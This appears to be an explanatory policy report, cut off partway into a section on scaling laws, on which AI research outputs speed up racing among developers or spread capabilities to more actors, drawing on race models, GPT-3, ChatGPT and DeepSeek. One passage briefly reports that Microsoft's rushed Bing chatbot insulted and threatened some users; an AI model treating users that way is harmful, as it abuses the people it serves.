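# Which AI research outputs most accelerate racing and proliferation

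## What research outputs are, and how racing differs from proliferation

A research output is anything AI research produces that another party could use, such as a benchmark result, a training method, a dataset, a model's answers, code or model weights. Developers disclose outputs in papers, downloads, products and public statements. Disclosure lets other scientists check and build on the work, and it puts useful tools in more hands. It can also have two effects that worry people who work on AI policy. The first is race dynamics, in which leading developers move faster and spend less on safety because their rivals are close or appear to be. The second is proliferation, in which more actors, of more kinds, gain a given AI capability. Outputs differ widely in how much they contribute to either effect, and some contribute heavily to one and hardly at all to the other.

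### How a large model is made

A developer needs compute, data and algorithms to make a large language model. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which is now well over 10²⁵ for the largest runs. The model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of words of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting them using a smaller, more selective set of material, such as worked examples, human ratings of answers, or problems with checkable solutions. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model, a step called inference.

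Post-training has usually taken far less compute than pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers add after the initial training and found that the extra training typically took under 1% of the original compute. The survey predates today's reasoning models. Capability gains now come increasingly from post-training, according to this year's International AI Safety Report, as covered in heise online's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*.

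Each stage produces things that outsiders can use:

- A capability result shows that a system can do something. Benchmark scores for a preview of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were public two months before the model itself, as Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, point out.
- A scaling result relates performance to model size, data and compute. From one well-known result developers learned that, on a fixed compute budget, many of them should train smaller models on more text.
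- An architecture is the design of the network, such as the transformer, on which nearly all current language models rest.
- A training method is a procedure for adjusting the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
- A dataset is material to train on. Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute, released all 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of its Dolma 3 collection.
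- Model answers, including the reasoning traces a model writes on the way to an answer, can themselves serve as training data for another model. This is distillation.
- Code includes the software that runs a training job. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe and release the program that Meta uses to pass data between chips.
- Model weights are the finished model. Meta let outsiders download those of Llama 2 in July 2023.

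Several of these kinds of output are what RAND, a policy research organisation, calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and groups them by the stage at which they apply. Pretraining and training-time insights include architectures, scaling laws, optimisers (the rules for adjusting weights) and ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights include human feedback and cheap forms of fine-tuning. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for example by compressing its weights or prompting it to reason in steps. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

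### Racing without proliferation, and the reverse

Meta's communication software is about as clear a case as exists of an output that only a few actors can use in full. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training, often fills several buildings. In Meta's network a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, and much of the engineering goes into hiding that delay. Si and colleagues report that their software cut the time of each training step for Llama 4 by up to 12% and made training start up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. Someone with eight GPUs in one machine does not have the problem that these gains solve. The companies that do have it are mostly Meta's direct competitors, and publication hands them an advantage that Meta would otherwise have kept. If it has any effect on racing, then, it works by bringing near-equals closer together,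 while the number of actors who can train such models stays where it was. (The case is not perfectly pure. The same software speeds up the running of a finished model spread over several machines by 15% to 80%, and far more organisations do that.)

Ai2's Olmo 3 is the opposite case. It has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Interconnects' article *Olmo 3* lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and a technical report as released with the weights. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the models trail the best frontier systems, but that an outsider could retrain them from scratch with what Ai2 published. A university group gains a working reasoning model and the means to study how it was made. A frontier developer, meaning one that trains at or near the highest current capability, gains a model weaker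 than its own, so the release does not change which developers lead. Ai2 describes the larger reasoning model as competitive with downloadable models from Qwen and DeepSeek, so Olmo 3 mainly added the data and the recipe to what people could already download.

A single release can also contribute to both racing and proliferation. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods in detail, which is proliferation. Heim and Huang read the timing of the release, in the week of the US presidential inauguration in January 2025, as an attempt to shake public confidence in the US lead. Whether or not they are right about the motive, racing depends partly on how close a rival looks, and a release can change that even when the real gap is wide.

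### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a better optimiser with a better prompt requires a common unit, and researchers often use training compute. To calculate the gain from a technique, Davidson and colleagues first measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and without the technique. They then measure the performance of a model with the technique and the same *C*, and estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A technique that helps as much as training with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

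One of their cases is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of arithmetic, facts and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks is at least 20. On question answering, it was compared with a model that had taken seven times as much compute.

So the same technique has different gains on different tests, and a gain of 20 in arithmetic is worth much less than 20 times the compute, which would have improved nearly everything. The figures are also rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often get only lower bounds from published scores. The gain also leaves out running costs. Some of the techniques they surveyed made each answer about 100 times more expensive, which matters little for demonstrating a capability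 but a lot for offering it to millions of people.

Some methods help more as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function *f(C)*, defined so that a run with the new method and compute *C/f(C)* matches a run with the old method and compute *C*. Small and large developers gain in proportion if *f* is the same at every *C*, but the largest developers gain most if *f* rises with *C*, in which case the method is called scale-dependent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared selected algorithms case by case and found that scale-dependent methods tend to be the most important, though it does not explain why some methods depend on scale and others do not.

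### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of what happens to a field when training becomes more efficient. It treats performance as a function of the money invested in training, *p = f(i)*, which combines how much compute a dollar buys with how much performance that compute yields. Better chips or better algorithms raise the performance achievable at every level of investment. A given level of performance then requires less investment, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and a given investment achieves higher performance (the performance effect). In the paper's example of falling cost, training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

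They then trace how a "Capability X" spreads through three groups of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier, secondary actors can pay for substantial training runs but do not try to lead, and compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small projects. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach Capability X first, followed by the secondary actors and then the compute-limited actors. By the time an individual can train a model with Capability X, the large investors have moved well beyond it.

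That conclusion rests on assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax. They assume constant budgets, but leaders have raised theirs much faster than others, which widens the gap. They assume that an actor has only the models it trains itself, but many actors use products or download weights. They also assume that everyone has equal access to the improvements, which depends on what developers disclose. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. If a company keeps a method to itself, the method produces a performance effect for that company and no access effect for anyone. Publication extends both effects to every actor able to use the method.

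The leaders' advantage can also shrink without secrecy or leaks. For some tasks, extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains have almost no value. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up. In trading, litigation and other contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, leaders may instead keep their advantage, since even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

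Heim and Huang applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek V3, the base model behind R1. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 export-compliant Nvidia H800 chips. Heim and Huang disagreed with the many commentators who took this as proof that large clusters no longer mattered. They argued that the efficiency gains behind V3 would probably let other companies build stronger systems on their larger clusters, and that DeepSeek had likely needed a good deal of compute for the trial and error that produced those gains.

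### A worked example

Suppose a capability takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train with current methods, and someone publishes a method that needs only a third of the compute at every scale. (Pilz and colleagues give GPT-4 as the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.) We can compare what the method does for three actors who all have the data and staff to use it.

| Training compute available | Equivalent compute with the method | Distance from the capability |
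|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3×10²² FLOP | 3,000 times short before, 1,000 times short after |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3×10²⁵ FLOP | 3 times short before, reaches it after |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3×10²⁷ FLOP | 33 times over before, 100 times over after |

The actor with 10²⁵ FLOP gets the access effect, so one more party now has the capability. The actor with 10²⁷ FLOP already had the capability and gets a performance effect. It still has 100 times the equivalent compute of the smaller actor.

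So far nothing has obviously intensified a race. But there may be a second frontier developer, also with 10²⁷ FLOP, competing with the one that invented the method. While the method is secret, the inventor can train as if it had 3×10²⁷ FLOP. Publication quickly removes that threefold lead, which leaves the two developers level and gives each a reason to hurry.

Now suppose the method's effect depends on scale, with no gain at 10²² FLOP, a threefold gain at 10²⁵, and growth at the same rate beyond that. At 10²⁷ the gain is then a little over 6. The actor with 10²⁵ crosses the threshold as before, but its distance from the leaders roughly doubles, from a factor of 100 to about 208. Both versions of the method have the same effect on who holds this capability, but they differ considerably in how they affect the gap between this actor and the leaders.

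The method doesn't give the actor with 10²² FLOP the capability, because it still has 1,000 times too little compute. It could wait for further progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an actor whose compute stays constant would take between seven and eight years to close the original 3,000-fold shortfall, and longer if much of the progress comes from methods that work only at scale. But if someone who has the capability releases the weights, the actor can download them and needs only enough hardware to run the model. It may also be able to modify the model. Fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would take 3×10²³ FLOP, which is 30 times what the actor has, but Davidson and colleagues found techniques that took under 0.01%, or less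 than 3×10²¹ FLOP, which is within its limit.

### Properties by which to judge an output

The example shows that an output's effect depends on the recipient as well as the output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that help describe an insight. They had theft and leakage in mind, but the properties apply equally well to deliberate disclosure and to outputs other than insights.

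Complexity and size describe how much information the output contains. Anyone who reads a paper can learn an idea that fits in a few lines, but a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines spreads only if someone releases the code. Access is the number of people inside an organisation who need the output for their work. Medium and location are the forms in which the output exists, whether documents, source code, weights, or tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down. Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the output from a product. For example, launching a product can reveal the general idea of a reasoning model but may reveal nothing about a subtle training trick.

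The remaining two properties affect how much the output is worth to a recipient. Transferability is how easily the output carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or another party finds it independently. The RAND researchers see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is among the field's most valuable insights, and someone could explain it over the phone.

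How much a research output accelerates racing or proliferation depends partly on what else the recipient needs in order to use it. Using a recipe for a frontier model requires compute, data and engineers, while using the model's weights requires much less. An actor without those resources may still pass the recipe on to someone who has them.

Another is how soon others would have found the output anyway, because publication matters only for the time it saves them. RAND counts independent discovery under shelf life, but an output that stays useful for a decade might have been found by someone else a month later. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that half of them could have been developed under a cap of eight H100 GPUs. That suggests many laboratories had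 the hardware to find that half, but for most methods nobody knows how long they would have taken to think of them.

Research outputs also differ in whether their owner can undo a release. A company that offers a model through its own servers can add safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the product, although users keep the answers they have already collected. Pilz and colleagues describe the release of weights as "irreversible proliferation" because the developer gives up all control over copies. A published idea is just as hard to withdraw, but it becomes a capability only when someone does the work of using it.

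Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their comparison of weights and insights on that difference. Someone who obtains a frontier model's weight file has a working capability at once, without doing any research, while someone who obtains an insight has no model but can apply the insight to every model they train from then on. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who had learned of it before its publication could not have deployed anything new that day, but could have made every language model it trained later far more usable. On this view, an insight can be worth more than any single model if the recipient has the means to use it. An actor with 10²² FLOP should prefer the weights, while one with 10²⁷ FLOP, which probably already has a comparable model, should prefer the insight.

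The two cannot be fully separated in practice. Weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them, as the RAND researchers acknowledge in a footnote, and anyone who holds the weights can generate unlimited answers to train a successor on. Releasing weights therefore also gives part of the insight to a well-resourced follower, a developer that can train large models but trails the frontier.

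## Published capability results

A capability result gives outsiders less to work with than any other research output. A developer that reports a benchmark score or shows a system doing something new releases no weights and often little of the method. Rivals can still benefit, because they spend much of their effort deciding what to try, and someone else's success helps them decide.

Suppose a developer is considering an approach that would cost $100 million to test at full scale and return $300 million if it works. If the developer estimates a 20% chance of success, its expected loss is $40 million, so it doesn't pursue the approach. If a competitor then shows that the approach works and the developer raises its estimate to 90%, the same project has an expected gain of $170 million. The developer still knows no more about how to do it, but it now has a reason to move money and staff to the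 project. Its engineers will also treat a failed training run as a mistake to fix, whereas earlier they might have taken it as a sign that the idea was bad.

Developers can also use a published result to see how they compare with competitors. A company that learns it is slightly behind may speed up, while one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may drop out. An actor who could never have paid the $100 million gains very little from the result, so capability results should matter more for racing than for proliferation, unless the news persuades someone else to pay for the smaller actor's compute.

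The Soviet launch of Sputnik I is a historical example of a result made public without its method. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the US government had underestimated Soviet progress and that President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme low priority. He reversed that decision after the launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite was in orbit by January 1958. The Americans could launch within four months because they already had a programme under way.

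### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

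Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is roughly the probability that its AI would work. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it places on a rival's success multiplied by the leader's chance of success. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at min(1, Δ/*e*), the highest level that gives its rival no reason to overtake.

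With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, its rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.1, and would prefer that roughly 10% chance of success to losing, which gets it nothing. Halving the lead to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster to 80%, while halving the enmity and keeping the lead at 0.4 lowers it to 20%.

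Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations. With no information, teams don't know even their own capability. With private information, each knows its own, and with public information each knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Capability range *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
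| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When the range of capability, *µ*, is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety, so risk falls as *µ* grows. Public information is then worse than private information because the risk falls more slowly. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if that capability is low, and then wins only if its rival's is low too. The probability that both are low falls in proportion to 1/*µ*². When everything is public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/*µ*.

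Armstrong and colleagues conclude in the abstract that more information means more danger. Their table supports this less firmly than the wording suggests, since making everything public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when enmity is 0.5 and the range is 1. They acknowledge such exceptions in the body of the paper. The more robust result is that having no information is safest in every row, usually by a wide margin.

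That finding bears directly on published capability results. The paper argues that AI developers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability. They knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution, so they couldn't tell whether they were strong or weak contenders. When another team succeeds using known resources, everyone else learns something about what their own resources can achieve. In the model, this resembles a move from the first situation to the second, which raises the risk from 0% to 33% in the table's second row. Moving from there to full public knowledge adds only 9 points.

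### Testing the model's assumptions

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Luck plays a larger role in research, so Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability in their study of two states developing a dangerous military technology. The first state wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' performance levels (capability minus safety) and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. The original model is the limit as *m* becomes infinite.

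This change reverses part of the finding. In the plotted case, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above. This is because two evenly matched states gain less from cutting safety when luck will settle much of the outcome. If they can see that they are evenly matched, they quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. A state that sees only its own capability responds more slowly. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness.

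Nobody has measured decisiveness (*m*) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching among many ideas for something that works. By that account, decisiveness seems high for training a larger model along a known trend and low for finding a replacement for the transformer. If so, a published result may raise decisiveness as well as reveal capability, because it replaces an open search with work toward a known goal. In their model, higher decisiveness raises the risk for most parameter values.

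The atomic bomb shows how knowing that a technology is feasible can intensify a race to build it, even when the work is largely secret. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the work was largely secret, but the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. Funding rose until the project took 0.4% of US GDP in 1944. The government went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere; their calculations had by then suggested this was very unlikely.

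Secrecy did not prevent racing either. The Americans were competing with a German atomic bomb programme whose progress they could not see, and Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Something similar happened with missiles. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed, without evidence, that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the unsupported claim alarmed the Americans but might have discouraged them if Soviet leaders had backed it with proof.

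These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they are a weak test of the model because the classification is so flexible that almost any case could fit. Sputnik and Khrushchev's claim involve the same two countries in the same month, yet the paper classes the space race as a public race between close rivals and the missile race as a private one across a wide gap.

A small lead is also not always the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. A wider gap can raise the risk between bitter enemies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the option of a moratorium to a two-player race and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to choose it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however,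 find that both sides become less careful if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit.

The first two models also take the teams' capabilities as given and vary only what the teams know about them, but publication can change capabilities too. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers what happens when developers share algorithms and code. Their remaining differences come from compute and data, so more of them end up near the front and the leader's margin shrinks. He gives the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader with a year's margin can do that work and remain ahead, but one with a month's margin would have to give up first place to do it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a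 system run a hundred times slower. A bare capability result probably narrows the gap less than code would, but it saves followers the time they would have spent on other approaches.

### GPT-3 and the case for scaling

The best evidence on how much time a published capability result saves comes from GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Seven of the nine count as "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they resemble GPT-3 in design and purpose and are at least about as capable. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

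DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, but didn't publish it for another year. It seems to have been developing Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 became public, so GPT-3 can't explain all of the work done in those seven months. Meta released the first open model to match GPT-3, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard for equality, as it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get access.

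Cottier ranked the factors that weren't strictly necessary for building GPT-3-like models but made it easier or more likely. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities ranked first, compute from sponsors second, and open-source tools for large training runs third. The main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering experience.

The ranking makes most sense for the largest companies. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the compute. According to the study, they lacked a conviction that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making them larger would bring such predictable gains. OpenAI had bet on that idea earlier than its competitors. Once GPT-3 had shown that the bet paid off, both laboratories built models of their own, and Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.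 (The paper on scaling laws that OpenAI published four months earlier made a quantitative case for the same bet, so GPT-3 wasn't the only source of the idea.)

Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to find either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He gives the same estimate and interval for how much GPT-3 accelerated language-model work at Google and DeepMind. He began with trends in training compute before GPT-3. One trend put the first language model of that size in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3 appeared, and others gave gaps of 9 to 75 months. Combining several methods, he concluded that GPT-3 had come about 11 months early.

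He then revised the estimate after talking to people who had worked in the field. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had moved other laboratories in this direction about a year early. But Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. He lowered the estimate to six months because of her answer and the interest that large companies had been taking in language models since 2018.

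The six-month estimate is a considered guess based on extrapolated trends and a few interviews, and its interval of 1 to 18 months covers everything from a negligible effect to a very large one. Cottier warns that many of his estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, that he often generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his main conclusions rest partly on intuition. He later added that the report had sat more or less finished for some months, and that he had missed evidence from that period which should have changed his views.

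He could not tell what had influenced Google and DeepMind. It might have been the paper, the excitement that followed weeks later, or what their staff had heard from people at OpenAI. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* describes how OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and how few researchers showed much interest. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020, more than six weeks after publication. They peaked in the week of 19 July, when early users were posting examples of the model writing working software. A specialist could have learned most of what mattered from the paper in May, but nearly everyone else learned it from the demonstrations.

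Some smaller actors found sponsors. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free compute to EleutherAI, an independent research collective trying to reproduce GPT-3, and French public agencies provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM, a model of similar size to GPT-3 whose weights anyone could download. Publicity for GPT-3 presumably made such sponsors easier to find, although the study doesn't establish that. EleutherAI still couldn't get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion weights. Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's release. Over that period, news of GPT-3 seems to have sped up a few companies that could already afford the training, and to have contributed much less to proliferation.

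In his advice to developers, Cottier puts algorithmic insights first among the outputs that can do harm if published, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code. The list omits publicity, though he ranked it first among the accelerating factors. This may be partly because he treats the realisation that scaling works as an insight. If so, withholding a method while announcing its results would not have kept the most useful information from Google or DeepMind.

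### ChatGPT and DeepSeek's training cost

OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 showed how many people wanted to use a chatbot, but it taught rival researchers little about how to build one. OpenAI had published its method of training on human feedback earlier that year, and Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had released only to a limited extent. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a commentator's article, argues that OpenAI had understood that perceived leadership in AI came from products people use, and no longer from highly cited papers.

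The *New York Times* reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine. The same article calls the Bing launch rushed and blames financial pressure. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users. The launch is a reasonably clear example of a company spending less time on safety to move faster, although the harm was minor. It doesn't fit the race model neatly, because Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and partner and hoped to overtake a different rival, Google, in search.

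DeepSeek's reported training cost had an even larger effect, partly because people misread it. In December 2024 the company's technical report on V3 put training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated plainly that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

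Rethink Priorities' figures for the older models give some idea of how much spending the cost of a final run can exclude. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million in compute, and $49 million with trial and error included. For OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million and $6 million. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, V3's total compute cost was around $20 million, excluding salaries. This is only an illustration, because the models are years apart and his intervals are wide, but a total several times the published figure would be normal.

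DeepSeek's reported training cost had been public for a month before markets reacted. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release of R1 and with DeepSeek's app at the top of the US download charts, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors seem to have concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. Alphabet and Amazon, among the largest buyers, evidently disagreed. Within two weeks, they announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion respectively in 2025, well above the year before. Neither company's decision can be traced to DeepSeek, but the news did not slow their spending plans, which is consistent with the argument Heim and Huang made at the time about efficiency and large clusters.

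President Trump described DeepSeek in terms of a race, calling it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the app and Australia banned it from government devices, but over privacy and security concerns that did not depend on the cost of training.

As with GPT-3, the technical document attracted much less attention than a product the public could try. DeepSeek's figure also suggests that a capability result can affect a race even when people misunderstand it. In the models, how careful a leader is depends on how close it believes its rival to be. A report that makes a rival's achievement look four times cheaper than it was could make the leader less careful, even if the true gap hasn't changed.

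### Capability measurements in 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

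A table of published capability results puts competing companies' models on one scale, which comes fairly close to the public information assumed in the race model. It mostly lacks the models that companies haven't released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this gap in a race model by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and begin to produce profits and risks, only after a deployment lag. During the lag, a developer knows its own position but has to guess its rivals'.

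Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI can do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If these figures are right, they matter more to a rival than a benchmark score does, because a company whose AI does much of its research may soon pull further ahead. But rivals can't easily check them. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and each company chose its own definitions. If the missile race is a guide, a striking claim that rivals can't verify may alarm them more than a verified one would. Neither company's rivals have said publicly whether the figures changed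 their plans.

Published capability results may also be the best warning that anyone outside AI companies gets. Bostrom argues more generally that openness about capabilities helps governments see when they might need to intervene, and helps society direct effort towards risks that are really approaching. This openness doesn't require disclosing code or technical detail. His overall verdict is mixed, because the information that helps a government prepare also shows competitors how close they are. He considers openness about safety techniques much easier to support.

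*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, explains that advance warning of a dangerous capability can help outsiders prepare safeguards and speed up defensive technology. Such warning is especially valuable before an irreversible step such as releasing weights. But the standard points out that companies often present these results with little documentation, or alter public benchmarks without explaining how. Readers can't prepare properly for a capability if the report doesn't make clear what the test measured.

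Much of the disagreement about publishing measurements is about how much detail to include and who should see it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest of competing parties, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) considers sharing only among the government institutes that test AI models. It finds that sharing detailed test results would build trust between the institutes but could strain their relations with developers. It also finds that leaked test methods could help malicious users obtain the capabilities the tests were meant to detect. A score alone would give those users much less help. Its main danger is that it intensifies racing,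 which it can do even if the test method stays secret.

Withholding scores can also do harm by leaving governments with less warning of risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about risks harder. If so, publishing results could intensify a race that then leads developers to stop publishing them, just as the risk grows.

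Distinguishing a result's warning effect from its racing effect would require evidence on who changed their behaviour after it was published, when they did so and what they already knew. A racing effect should be visible in rival companies' budgets, staffing and release dates, and a warning effect in safety spending, new testing bodies and laws. Cottier sought evidence of a racing effect through interviews. Internal planning documents from Google or DeepMind would be much stronger evidence, since they would show whether managers cited GPT-3 when they approved larger models. Most of the argument for a warning effect still rests on what governments could do with the information, and there is little measurement of what they have done.

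The timing of the responses to GPT-3 and ChatGPT allows a rough comparison. The GPT-3 paper helped persuade specialists at rival laboratories, and DeepMind had finished a stronger model by the end of 2020, but no government made a comparable response. After ChatGPT launched, rival products followed within about ten weeks. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety about eleven months after the launch, and both it and the US government announced institutes to test advanced models. Other things had changed by then, including the models themselves, so the comparison can't establish cause. It does suggest that a technical paper mainly informs people who are able to compete, and that governments respond when the public can see the capability for itself, when competitors already know about it.

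## Scaling results

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, that estimates how good a larger model would be. A developer can use one to predict the results of a large training run before paying for it, and to decide how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Anyone who reads the published formula can do the same without repeating the smaller runs.

### What a scaling law predicts

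These laws predict loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The usual inputs are *N*, the number of weights (called parameters in this literature), and *D*, the number of training tokens. Training compute follows from the two:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each token, the model's prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

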